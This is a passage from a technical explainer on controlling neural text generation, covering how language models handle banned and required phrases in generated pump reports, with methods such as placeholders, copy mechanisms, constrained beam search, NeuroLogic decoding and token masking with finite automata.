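Rana also found that successes and failures diverge in the last six of the network's 28 layers. In these layers, the feed-forward units, the neurons that add to each token's score, raise the banned word's score. The attention units, which bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt, end up lowering it. For words at high pressure, the final layer's feed-forward units raised the score by 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2. Some of this difference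 follows from the definition, since a failure is a case where the banned word scored highest. Rana got firmer evidence by replacing the network's internal state in a late layer with the state from a run without the ban. This made the word more probable in successes, by up to 0.38, and less probable in failures, by up to 0.15.

### The white bear

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, which psychologists call ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they asked for a text about farm animals, forbade any mention of sheep, and added up to 1,024 tokens of other material. They then measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep".

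The banned word was most probable shortly after the ban and became less probable as more text followed. Related material, such as a sentence about cows and pigs, produced the strongest rebound, and repeating the surrounding text produced the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound.

This is weaker evidence against bans than it may seem. The main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of text. Language models tend to favour words that have just occurred, so "sheep" might show a similar pattern after a prompt that *asked* for sheep. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small from 2019, had not been trained to follow instructions. Mann and colleagues also note that they measured probabilities and did not have the models write complete texts.

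The two studies also differ on the mechanism. Mann and colleagues traced the rebound in Llama 3 8B to a few attention units in the middle layers. Rana found that attention to the banned word was about the same in failures and successes, and that the late feed-forward units made the larger difference. The studies used different models and measurements, so both accounts could be right.

### From one word to a whole report

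One-word tests are unusually hard in one respect, because they have a single good answer and the model can obey the ban only by giving a worse one. The model can nearly always word a report on a pump another way, but a report also gives the banned phrase many chances to appear. If each of ten sentences had an independent 0.5% risk of containing the phrase, about 5% of reports would break the ban.

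Tests with longer texts are more encouraging. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 cards from the Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five related ones. Each description could be up to 30 words long. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34% of descriptions when the prompt did not mention them, and in 91% when the prompt listed them. GPT-OSS-20B avoided them in 72% of descriptions with the list, and in 97% when it could also reason before answering. Its remaining failures with reasoning were all words that shared a root with a forbidden word, which the prompt also ruled out. Overall, listing the words did far more good than harm, even in these small models.

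Vasileva reports a similar pattern for forbidden words. The 15 models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 90% of the time on average across all numbers of rules, ten points better than for required words. Refusals may explain part of that lead, because a model that declines to write the text also leaves out the forbidden word.

For the pump client, Rana's main lesson is probably that the model is more likely to break the ban when the banned phrase would fit naturally. "Safe to operate" fits best when every reading is normal, so most breaches should occur in reports on healthy pumps. A developer can estimate the risk in advance by generating a few hundred reports without the ban and counting how often the phrase appears. If it never does, the ban may not be worth adding. None of this applies to banning a meaning, because all the rates above count a paraphrase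 of the banned phrase as a success.

### Rewording the ban

If naming a phrase can prime the model to write it, the obvious remedy is not to name it. Rana proposes three ways of doing this: banning a whole category ("Do not mention any cities"), describing what the answer should contain, and hinting at the word without writing it. Mann and colleagues also suggest telling the model what to focus on instead. For the pump report, the instruction might read:

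> State the readings, their limits and any required action. Do not comment on whether the pump can run.

Neither study tested such wordings. Rana expects them to help where the ban raised the word's probability, which was about a quarter of failures, but not where the model was strongly inclined to use the word anyway. Rewording the ban also changes the rule. The instruction above is probably closer to what the client means, since it also covers "can keep running". But it might discourage the model from writing the correct warning "The pump is not safe to run", and it no longer includes the three words the client's lawyers object to.

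A developer could settle this for a particular model in an afternoon. They would generate reports from the same set of readings with three prompts (one with no ban, one with a ban that names the phrase, and one with a ban that doesn't name it), then count how often the phrase appears in each batch.

### What 99% means

Suppose a prompt has a 99% satisfaction rate on each of the two rules, and the plant issues 10,000 pump reports a year. The ban applies to every report, so about 100 of them will contain "safe to operate". The stop sentence is required only in reports of overheated bearings. If these make up 5% of the total, or 500 reports, about five a year will omit it. At 98%, the figures double to 200 and ten. At 99.9%, they fall to ten reports a year with the banned phrase and one missing stop sentence every two years.

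To show at the usual 95% confidence level that a prompt works at least 99.9% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 test reports without a breach. For the stop sentence, all 3,000 must be about overheated bearings. This plant would take six years to produce that many, so most of the readings would have to be invented. The developer must repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

The breaches may also be concentrated on particular prompts. When Vasileva had three models answer the same prompts five times, they tended to fail on the same prompts each time. This also limits what a plant can gain by regenerating a faulty report. A particular combination of readings might therefore produce a report without the stop sentence nearly every time it occurs, even though 99% of all reports on overheated bearings include the sentence.

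## Putting the required wording in the input

When the rule is in the prompt, the network has to apply it. Ordinary code can instead check whether the rule is triggered and, if so, pass the required wording to the network along with the readings. The network then only has to express what it receives. Most methods of this kind date from 2016 to 2023, when developers usually trained a small network for a single kind of report.

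### Placeholders

A placeholder is a token that stands for a fixed piece of text. Before training, a program replaces that text with the placeholder throughout the example reports, so the network learns where the placeholder belongs. After generation, ordinary code puts the text back. *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation* (2020) notes that such two-step methods are common in practice. For the pump client, the network might write:

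> The bearing temperature is 96 °C, which is 6 °C above its limit. STOP_SENTENCE

The network generates a placeholder instead of the stop sentence, so it cannot get the sentence's wording wrong. The placeholder may still fail to appear, but this depends on the probability of one token instead of many. If the network generates each required token with probability 0.99, the placeholder appears in 99% of samples and a complete 20-token sentence in 82%. This method does not constrain the rest of the report.

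Developers have mostly used placeholders for names and numbers, which must fit the grammar around them. *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation* (2018) uses different placeholders for values that begin with a vowel and values that begin with a consonant, so the network can learn to write "an" before "Italian" and "a" before "fast food". *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation* (2021) illustrates a similar problem with plurals, using the example "there are 2 X that have free parking", where X stands for "guesthouse". It adds a second small network that adjusts each value to its context, but that network might also alter words that a client wants verbatim. A complete sentence needs no adjustment, so it suits a placeholder better than a name does.

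Large language models can write placeholders without special training. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refer to data fields by name in double curly brackets, and a parser then filled in the values. In 20 basketball summaries per model, over 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field, though this figure doesn't account for references the models should have included but didn't. In up to 4% of outputs, depending on the model and task, at least one reference failed and the reader saw the word "undefined". When GPT-4 had examples to follow, using placeholders made its biographies more like human-written ones but its basketball summaries less so.

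### Copying from the input

Copying puts the actual words in the input and makes it easier for the network to repeat them. CopyNet and pointer-generator networks, both from the mid-2010s, add a second route to the output. At each step, the network mixes its usual probabilities with the probability of copying a token from the input:

> p(token) = g × p(token from the vocabulary) + (1 − g) × p(token copied from the input)

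The network recomputes the weight g, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. Suppose it has written "Stop the pump before", and "inspection" has a probability of 0.60 by the ordinary route and 0.98 by the copying route. If g is 0.2, the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90. Copying makes the right word much more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Current language models can copy text without a separate copying mechanism, though not always exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from long documents, and counted an answer as correct only if every character matched. They also tested fine-tuning and their own method, CopyGen.

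| Exact matches, in % | Contract clauses | Scientific passages | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Both | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

When the last few tokens of the output match a stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes the tokens that come next in the source. It compares each proposed token's score with that of the highest-scoring alternative. A small trained component adjusts the difference, and CopyGen accepts tokens until the adjusted difference falls below a threshold. Because this component can be wrong about a token, the method remains a soft constraint.

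In the contract task, the models had to find the right clause, copy it and put it into a set format. Fine-tuning raised the score from 14% to 95%, so finding and formatting the clause probably accounted for much of the difficulty. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 56% without fine-tuning. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on highly repetitive ones, such as 300 identical characters. A five-word stop sentence should be far easier to copy than either. Rewording is a more likely problem, and *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that training models to be helpful and concise can encourage it.

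### Supplying a wording for every fact

*How to Make Neural Natural Language Generation as Reliable as Templates* (Elder, O'Connor and Foster, 2020) extends this idea from one phrase to the whole text. It uses the E2E dataset, which pairs about 50,000 short restaurant descriptions with lists of up to eight facts, such as price range and customer rating. The method has five steps.

1. Find the surface forms, the exact words that each human writer used for each fact. Regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match several wordings at once, pick out "5 star rating" for a customer rating of 5 out of 5.
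2. Add these words to the input. The entry for this fact becomes "customer rating 5 out of 5 5 star rating". The text that the network must learn to write stays the same.
3. Train a network with a copy mechanism on the extended inputs. It learns that the supplied words reappear in the text.
4. Choose words for new inputs. No human description exists for these, so a program supplies the most common wording of each fact in the training data.
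5. Restrict decoding, so that beam search discards any text that breaks a rule.

They tested the method on 630 inputs and compared it with systems from the E2E challenge, a competition on the same dataset. A text counted as accurate if it expressed all the facts in the input and no others.

| System | Accurate texts | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Same network without the method | 426 (68%) | 0.68 |
| TGen, the challenge baseline | 502 (80%) | 0.66 |
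| Slug2Slug, the challenge winner | 582 (92%) | 0.66 |
| Network with surface forms | 630 (100%) | 0.63 |
| TUDA, a template system | 630 (100%) | 0.57 |

Most of the plain network's errors were omissions: 191 of its texts left out at least one fact. Supplying the words eliminated these errors.

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written ones, and it is a doubtful guide to quality. Here the network with the highest BLEU score was also the least accurate. Some of the drop in BLEU from 0.68 to 0.63 probably comes from always using the most common wording, while the human descriptions vary. Elder and colleagues argue that little variety was lost in practice, because existing neural systems used only about three surface forms per fact, while human writers had used an average of 133. They also hoped their texts would read more naturally than the templates because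 they were shorter, averaging 23 tokens against 32, but they did not ask people to rate them.

### How far the guarantee goes

Elder and colleagues say restricted decoding can guarantee that a text expresses all the supplied surface forms and no others, but the only restriction in their experiment was a hard ban on the word "restaurant" when the input didn't contain it. The network learned to include "5 star rating" and other phrases without any rule forcing it to. The 100% is therefore an observed satisfaction rate rather than a guarantee, and 630 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%.

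The scoring also favoured the method, because the regular expressions used to create the inputs were modified versions of those in the scoring program. The network had therefore trained on the kinds of phrases that the program recognised, while another system might lose credit for expressing a fact in words that the patterns missed. This bias may be small, since the templates also scored 100%. But using similar patterns for the inputs and the scoring can hide mistakes that affect both. For example, the published pattern for a cheap price range looks for "cheap" or "inexpensive", and taken alone it would also match "not cheap".

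The scoring problem doesn't arise for the pump client, because a plain text search can check for a verbatim sentence. Training the model to include the sentence doesn't guarantee that it will appear. To guarantee it, the developer could use a beam search that forces phrases into the text.

Elder and colleagues also suggested limiting the network's vocabulary to the content words in the input and a couple of hundred function words, such as "the" and "not". They proposed this to speed up decoding, but it would also help block forbidden sentences. If the input lacks "safe", "operate", "keep" and "running", the network can write neither "safe to operate" nor "can keep running". It could still write "Do not stop the pump before inspection", which needs only the words of the stop sentence and two function words.

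The approach also requires someone to write the patterns for each new kind of report, which Elder and colleagues call a major weakness.

### Matching a tree of meanings

A year earlier, Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had constrained the structure of the text instead of its words. They worked on Facebook's weather system. Its input is a tree that lists the facts and the relations between them, such as a contrast between a warm day and a cold evening. The network writes ordinary words but marks with labelled brackets which part of the tree they express. A pump report in this style might read:

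> [temperature The bearing is at 96 °C], [excess 6 °C above its limit]. [action_stop Stop the pump before inspection.]

Beam search checks every bracket against the input tree. It rejects an opening bracket if its label doesn't belong at that point or has already appeared there. It rejects a closing bracket, or the end of the text, if a required part is still missing. The brackets do not appear in the final report. Both versions of the network in the comparison below received the tree as input, but only one used these checks.

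| Result, in % | Restaurants, no checks | Restaurants, checks | Weather, no checks | Weather, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets match the tree | 94.9 | 99.3 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| People judge the text correct | 83.9 | 85.9 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| The same, for difficult inputs | 54.4 | 66.1 | 86.0 | 93.4 |

The checks barely affected grammar or BLEU, but they left the network without any valid output for about 1.5% of the weather inputs, often because it kept repeating a word ("will be be be"). The figures above exclude those inputs.

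Raters found many more errors in the restaurant texts than the brackets indicated. When Balakrishnan and colleagues examined 35 of these disagreements, they traced 22 to missing information in the data's trees and six to confusion among the raters. The other seven were real errors by the network, which sometimes put the wrong content inside a correct bracket. The network could also add an invented fact without any bracket, which the checks could not catch.

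Elder and colleagues correctly objected that the method guarantees the brackets but not the words inside them, although their own experiment did not enforce the words either. The consequences can be serious. In the pump example, "[action_stop Keep the pump running.]" passes every check. A developer could prevent this by allowing only a placeholder inside the action bracket. Balakrishnan and colleagues already used placeholders for restaurant names and temperatures.

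### Tracking what is still missing

A network that receives a list of required items can lose track of which ones it has already expressed. Wang, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Mention Flags (MF)*, attach a number to each input token and update it as the text grows. The flag is 0 if the token is not a requirement, 1 if it is a requirement that the text has yet to mention, and 2 once the text has mentioned it. The words of a longer phrase change together, and only when the phrase is complete. With two requirements for a pump report, the flags develop as follows:

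| Text so far | Flag for "96 °C" | Flag for the stop sentence |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 1 |
| The bearing temperature is 96 °C. | 2 | 1 |
| The bearing temperature is 96 °C. Stop the pump before | 2 | 1 |
| The bearing temperature is 96 °C. Stop the pump before inspection. | 2 | 2 |

The network turns each flag into a vector and uses it to compute attention over the input. In the training examples, no flag is still 1 when the text ends, so the network learns not to stop before it has mentioned everything.

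On the E2E restaurant data, the flags raised the satisfaction rate of T5, a pre-trained language model, from 96.6% to 100%, and its BLEU score from 67.4 to 68.3 on a scale of 100. A beam search that forces phrases also reached 100%, but with a BLEU score of 67.1. Generating the texts took 19 minutes with flags, compared with 17 for the unmodified model and 438 for another phrase-forcing search.

These rates allow for synonyms, so "welcome children" counts as a mention of "family friendly". The synonym lists came from the scoring program that Elder and colleagues used. The method can also require an exact match, but Wang and colleagues left control over whole sentences to future work. On two other tasks, writing a sentence from given words and describing photographs, T5 with flags satisfied 99.6% and 98.3% of the requirements. A small network without pre-training included only 49% of the required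 words that were absent from its training data, compared with 2% without flags. The flags inform the network but do not prevent it from ending a report while one of them is still at 1.

### Content plans

A content plan lists what a text should cover and in what order. *Plan-then-Generate* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2021) uses one network to propose a plan, an ordered list of data fields, and a second to write a text from it. Users can replace the plan with their own. Raters gave the texts 1.74 out of 2 for following the proposed plans, about the same as they gave human-written texts. The score fell to 1.55 when the researchers shuffled the plans, probably because such orders were rare in the training data.

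Mehta, Qader and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Control of Sentence Segmentation and Entity Positioning in Neural NLG*, had found a larger drop. They tagged each restaurant fact with numbers for the sentence and position where it should appear. The network misplaced or omitted 0.7% of facts under the most common plans and 32% under random ones, some of which made little sense as text. A pump client who wants the stop sentence at the top could have the same problem if all the training reports put it at the end.

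*Enhancing factualness and controllability of Data-to-Text Generation via data Views and constraints* (Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter kind of plan for basketball reports. The plan assigns each sentence a small part of the data, such as one player's figures for one game, and the network can attend to and copy from only that part. Such a plan can reserve a sentence for the required action, but the network still generates the wording. A simple fixed plan produced fewer errors than more elaborate ones, but one report still credited a player with 12 assists instead of 14, and its sentence about a Miami Heat player began "Bam Adebayo, it wasn't enough to overcome the Heat".

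### What has replaced these methods

Since 2025, general-purpose language models have made much of this machinery unnecessary. Developers can put a table directly into the prompt, as *EpiNarrate* (2026) describes, and add a plan or a required sentence in plain language. Position in the prompt can still affect the output. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) found that GPT-4 was more likely to use keywords from the beginning of a list, while Llama 3 8B was more likely to use those from the end.

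Some systems still use the older division of labour, in which code decides what to report and a network writes the text. *EpiNarrate*, which describes epidemic projections, uses rules to select the facts and block invalid comparisons before a language model writes anything. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give code more control, an approach they call claim-locked reporting. Code fixes each claim, its numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may state the claim. Code also writes the numbers and tables, and the language model adds only short connecting paragraphs.

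Fan and colleagues repeatedly generated brain scan reports from the same data and measured how much the numbers in them overlapped. The overlap was 32% when the language model wrote freely, 61% when it chose which findings and numbers went into a template, and 98.5% with locked claims. In a separate test on clinical trials, human reviewers checked 120 reports per method. The direction of an effect was reversed in 17 of the template reports and none of the claim-locked ones. The claim-locked system received the correct direction as part of its data, so this result is less surprising than it looks. If the data contain an error, the numbers can also be consistent across reports and still be wrong.

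A pump report could work the same way, with code supplying the readings and the stop sentence. The weak point is the connecting text, where "safe to operate" could still appear. Although the model was told to be cautious, the claim-locked brain-scan reports still averaged 0.75 strongly worded sentences without any qualification, compared with 2.25 for the template version.

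## Searching for outputs that contain a required phrase

A network can have the stop sentence in its input and still end the report without generating it. Ordinary beam search doesn't prevent this, because it ranks partial texts by probability alone. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed searches that also keep track of required phrases. Much of this work was on machine translation, where a customer may require particular technical terms, but the methods work with any network that generates one token at a time. They don't change the network's weights.

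### Grid beam search

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, group partial texts by the number of required tokens they contain. Suppose the required sentence is "Stop the pump before inspection." and it has six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Group 0 holds texts with none of these tokens, group 1 holds texts that have reached "Stop", and so on up to group 6, where the sentence is complete. Each group has its own beam, so a text is ranked only against texts of the same length that contain the same number of required tokens.

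At each step, the search can extend a text in three ways:

- Generate: add one of the network's most probable next tokens. The text stays in its group.
- Start: add the first token of a required phrase, however improbable it is. The text moves up one group.
- Continue: add the next token of a phrase that the text has already started. The text again moves up one group.

A text in the middle of a phrase can only continue, so nothing can come between "Stop the" and "pump". One successful route looks like this:

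| Text so far | Last move | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The bearing is at 96 °C. | generate | 0 |
| The bearing is at 96 °C. Stop | start | 1 |
| The bearing is at 96 °C. Stop the | continue | 2 |
| The bearing is at 96 °C. Stop the pump before inspection. | continue | 6 |

The search tries starting the required sentence at every step and uses the network's probabilities to choose its position, so the developer doesn't have to specify one. Suppose that "Stop" has a probability of 0.05 after a complete sentence and 0.0001 after "The bearing", and that everything else is equally probable. The text in the table is then 500 times as probable as "The bearing Stop the pump before inspection. is at 96 °C." An ordinary beam search might have dropped both, since other continuations can be more probable than even 0.05. This search keeps the better text because texts without the phrase are in another group.

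Only texts in the top group count as finished, which makes the phrase a hard constraint. The search can still reach its length limit before any text in that group has ended, so developers need a fallback.

Grouping requires extra computation. If the client adds a second sentence, "Call the duty engineer now.", there are 12 required tokens and therefore 13 groups. With a beam of 5, the search handles up to 65 partial texts per step instead of 5. The groups are independent within a step, so a computer can process them in parallel.

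Hokamp and Liu tested the method by translating software texts from English. A program extracted technical terms from earlier translations, and the search had to include them in its output. To check whether the search placed the terms sensibly, the researchers also added the same terms to the ordinary translations, either at random positions or all at the beginning.

| BLEU score | German | French | Portuguese |
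|---|---|---|---|
| No required terms | 26.17 | 32.45 | 15.41 |
| Terms at random positions | 25.18 | 31.48 | 18.26 |
| Terms at the beginning | 26.44 | 34.51 | 20.43 |
| Grid beam search | 27.99 | 35.05 | 29.15 |

Grid search did best in all three languages. In French, putting the terms at the beginning achieved about four fifths of grid search's improvement, though the resulting text was almost certainly not good French. A correct phrase raises the BLEU score even when it is in the wrong place, so the scores exaggerate how much such methods improve a text.

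### Sharing one beam

The total beam size in grid search changes with the number of required tokens, which is awkward for graphics processors. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) keeps one beam of fixed size and divides its places among groups of texts that contain the same number of required tokens. At each step, the method collects three kinds of candidate: the most probable extensions overall, every text extended by a required token it still lacks, and every text extended by its own most probable token. It then fills the beam from the different groups.

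With a beam of 5 and four required tokens, each of the five groups gets one place. Early in the text, the higher groups have no candidates, so their places go to the nearest groups that can fill them. With 12 required tokens, the equal share rounds down to zero, so all five places go first to the top group, and any it can't fill go to the groups below. This favours texts that are furthest through the required phrases and may make phrases appear too early.

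Post and Vilar found that a beam of 5 was always enough to include the required words, but when they required four random words from a human translation, the BLEU score fell below that of an unconstrained search. Requiring a four-word phrase did not cause this drop, because its word order is fixed. A pump client who wants a complete sentence is therefore asking for something relatively easy.

The method can also abandon a required phrase partway through. If a text reads "Stop the pump before" and the next token is "cleaning", the search marks the phrase's tokens as missing again and can restart the phrase later. Grid search can't abandon a closed phrase.

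With a beam of 10, translation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence on a graphics card of the time, no matter how many words were required. This was three times as long as an unconstrained search took. Grid search with one text per group was about as fast for sentences with many required tokens, but its BLEU score was 25.6 instead of 26.7.

Dynamic beam allocation was fast enough to make very large jobs practical. In *ParaBank*, Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) used it to paraphrase 79.5 million English sentences, requiring some words and forbidding others. Given "How often do earthquakes occur?", with "often" forbidden and "frequently" required, their system produced "How frequently are earthquakes happening?"

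### Rules with "and", "or" and "not"

A client may accept either of two words, which a plain list of required phrases can't express. NeuroLogic, a search that Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, introduced, accepts rules such as:

> (stop OR halt) AND pump AND NOT safe

The parts joined by AND are called clauses. As a text grows, the search records whether each clause is unsatisfied but still possible, satisfied for now, satisfied for good, or broken for good. If capital letters don't matter, the pump rule develops like this:

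| Text so far | stop OR halt | pump | NOT safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bearing is too hot. | still possible | still possible | satisfied for now |
| The bearing is too hot. Halt the pump | satisfied for good | satisfied for good | satisfied for now |
| The bearing is too hot. Halt the pump until it is safe | satisfied for good | satisfied for good | broken for good |

The search discards the third text, although its advice is sound, because the rule bans "safe" on its own instead of "safe to operate".

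After each token, NeuroLogic removes texts that have broken a clause, are too improbable, or have satisfied too few clauses. It groups the remaining texts by *which* clauses they have permanently satisfied, whereas grid search only counts tokens. It then takes the best text from each group in turn until the beam is full. This keeps a text that has satisfied a difficult clause from losing its place to several that have satisfied the same easy one. Within a group, a text gets a bonus for being partway through a phrase. For example, a text with four of the six tokens of the stop sentence gets two thirds of the full bonus.

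NeuroLogic's constraints are soft. It penalizes unmet clauses and finally returns the most probable text among those that satisfy the most clauses, even if one is still unmet. Lu and colleagues had a network write recipes averaging 118 words, with every listed ingredient required and all others forbidden. Ordinary beam search included 86.5% of the listed ingredients, and NeuroLogic 95.8%. For every 100 listed ingredients, the recipes contained 14.3 invented ones with beam search and 0.6 with NeuroLogic. Lu and colleagues refer to a guarantee against extra ingredients, but NeuroLogic still added a few.

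### Looking ahead

NeuroLogic gives its bonus only after a phrase has begun, which may be too late if the text has gone in a direction where the phrase doesn't fit. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, added a look-ahead. For each candidate, the network provisionally writes several more tokens, and the search checks how probable the missing phrase becomes at any point in them. Candidates are then ranked by:

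> score = log p(text so far) + weight × log p(missing phrase soon)

Suppose the pump report could continue with "Overall," (probability 0.3) or "Required action:" (0.1). The probability that the stop sentence follows soon is 0.02 after "Overall," and 0.6 after "Required action:". With a weight of 1, "Overall," scores log 0.3 + log 0.02 ≈ −5.1, and "Required action:" scores log 0.1 + log 0.6 ≈ −2.8. The search ranks the less probable opening higher because the stop sentence is much more likely to follow it soon. In tests, looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best.

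The 2021 study compared the searches on the E2E restaurant data, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on 0.1% of the training examples (a few dozen descriptions).

| Search | Facts included, % | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 73.6 | 42.8 |
| Grid beam search | 94.1 | 40.7 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.6 | 47.6 |
| NeuroLogic with look-ahead | 100.0 | 49.2 |

Grid search made the texts more complete but slightly less like human ones, while both versions of NeuroLogic improved on both counts. Grid search's completeness score of 94.1% is surprisingly low for a method that guarantees the required phrases will appear. Some texts may have reached the length limit, or the scoring may have missed some wordings.

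The small training set also makes the searches look more useful than they would be with more data. With 5% of the training data, look-ahead raised the BLEU score by only 2.3 points, from 61.1 to 63.4. The T5 model described earlier, which was trained on all the data, satisfied nearly all its requirements without any special search.

### What is used now

These searches need the network's token probabilities at every step. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note that people now generally use language models through services that take in text and return text. Developers usually can't run a grid search on a model they rent this way, but they can on an open model running on their own machines.

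These searches are also less necessary now. As Arize's test showed, newer models can include long lists of required words from a prompt alone, and ordinary code can insert a fixed sentence. For a client like the pump operator, grid search and its successors are mostly obsolete. Researchers still work on hard constraints, using masks that block tokens and methods that preserve the model's probabilities.

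### When a forced phrase doesn't fit

Post and Vilar use a German sentence, which says that somebody was reportedly a high-ranking member from Berlin, to show the effect of requiring words that don't suit the content. The score is an output's average log-probability per token, so outputs with scores closer to zero are more probable.

| Required words | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | One should have been a high-ranking member from Berlin. | −0.217 |
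| is said to | One is said to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin. | −0.551 |
| Hamburg | One should have been a high-ranking member from Hamburg. | −1.165 |
| weak | One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin. | −1.431 |
| powerful, is said to, participant | One is said to have been a powerful participant from Berlin. | −1.988 |

The method works best in the second row, where the required words correct a mistranslation. With "weak", the search puts the word in a grammatical position, but the sentence makes no sense. The "Hamburg" output is more worrying for a fault-critical report because it reads well but is false. A low score isn't a reliable sign of such errors, since the last sentence is a fair translation and has the lowest score.

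Separate required words are harder to fit into a text than a phrase. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *LexC-Gen*, used the constrained search in Hugging Face's library to generate 100,000 English texts as raw material for training data in other languages. Each text had to contain ten random words from a dictionary. In many of the texts they checked, the search had just joined required words together without regard for grammar. Constrained search can also fail with fewer, related words. Grid search, given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape."

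A complete stop sentence is grammatical on its own, so requiring it largely avoids this problem, but a fragment can end up in a sentence with the opposite meaning. If the client requires only "stop the pump" and the network gives a high probability to texts that describe a healthy pump, the most probable text containing those words may be "There is no need to stop the pump." The developer can prevent this by requiring the whole sentence, together with the full stop or line break before it.

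As with a prompt, ordinary code has to check the trigger, and then add the stop sentence to the list of required phrases. NeuroLogic can express a condition on the text:

> (NOT "above its limit") OR "Stop the pump before inspection."

This clause is satisfied at first, but if the network writes "above its limit", the report must also include the stop sentence. A report that never mentions the overheating also satisfies the clause, though it is the one the client most needs to prevent. If the code requires the stop sentence by mistake, the search will force it into a report on a healthy pump, just as it put Hamburg in place of Berlin.

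### Why presence is harder to guarantee than absence

A search can't reject a text for lacking a required sentence until the text ends, because the sentence could still appear. By contrast, it can discard a text at the token that breaks a ban. After rejecting every text that ends without the required sentence, the search still has to find one that includes it.

Wiseman, Backurs and Stratos (2021) describe this asymmetry and test a way around it in *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors*. Their system retrieves 20 existing descriptions of similar restaurants, copies a long segment from one of them, and then inserts or replaces segments until the text fits the new data, using about seven operations per text. For comparison, they trained a second policy that could copy from the same descriptions but wrote one token at a time from left to right.

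The researchers wanted every output to have at least three sentences, which only about 8% of the training texts had. They gave both policies only descriptions with three or more sentences to copy from, and left the search unchanged. The splicing policy produced at least three sentences in 87.2% of outputs, compared with 73.5% for the token-by-token policy.

The splicing policy failed when it replaced the end of a sentence. Wiseman and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore reach 100% by forbidding it to replace a full sentence. The three sentences are there from the beginning, so the search only has to reject operations that remove one. A token-by-token search starts with no sentences to preserve. It could block the end of the text until the third full stop, but the network would then have to keep generating text after it had covered the data, and might repeat content or add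 unsupported information.

Including a required phrase is harder to guarantee than excluding a forbidden one, but it doesn't necessarily damage the text more. In *ParaBank*, human ratings of how well paraphrases preserved meaning averaged 79.6 without constraints, 78.8 when one fairly rare word was required, and 76.1 when one common word was forbidden. Forbidding three common words lowered the average to 66.7. However, the required word came from the sentence being paraphrased, so it was bound to suit the meaning.

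Splicing can introduce errors because a copied segment may include facts about something else. In 50 biographies generated by the splicing policy, Wiseman and colleagues counted six explicit contradictions of the data, compared with one for an ordinary network that could copy from its input. These errors tended to occur when the system copied a segment with a wrong detail and never replaced it. For example, a pump report built from last month's text could contain the required stop sentence but also last month's temperature.

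## Blocking tokens during generation

To enforce a ban, a program only has to act at the token that would complete the forbidden phrase, so it can do without a beam. It uses a mask, which sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, describe the usual loop:

1. Work out from the rule's current state which tokens may come next.
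2. Mask all the others and let the network choose from the rest.
3. Update the state with the chosen token, and repeat.

In practice, the program replaces the score of each blocked token with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, give the formula for a permitted token:

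> new p(token) = p(token) / sum of p over all permitted tokens

Suppose the network has written "The pump is safe to" and gives "operate" a probability of 0.80, "run" 0.15 and "use" 0.05 as the next word. The mask removes "operate" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.20, so "run" rises to 0.75 and "use" to 0.25. The resulting text always obeys the rule but may not make sense, partly because rescaling at every step distorts the probabilities of whole texts.

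### An automaton for one phrase

To forbid the phrase "safe to operate", the program must block "operate" after "safe to" but not in "Operate the valve by hand." It uses a finite automaton to track how much of the phrase is at the end of the text generated so far. If every word is a single token, the automaton needs three states, for zero, one or two words of the phrase.

| State | Text ends with | Next word "safe" | Next word "to" | Next word "operate" | Any other word |
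|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no part of the phrase | go to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 |
| 1 | "safe" | stay in 1 | go to 2 | go to 0 | go to 0 |
| 2 | "safe to" | go to 1 | go to 0 | blocked | go to 0 |

On a partial pump report, the automaton moves like this:

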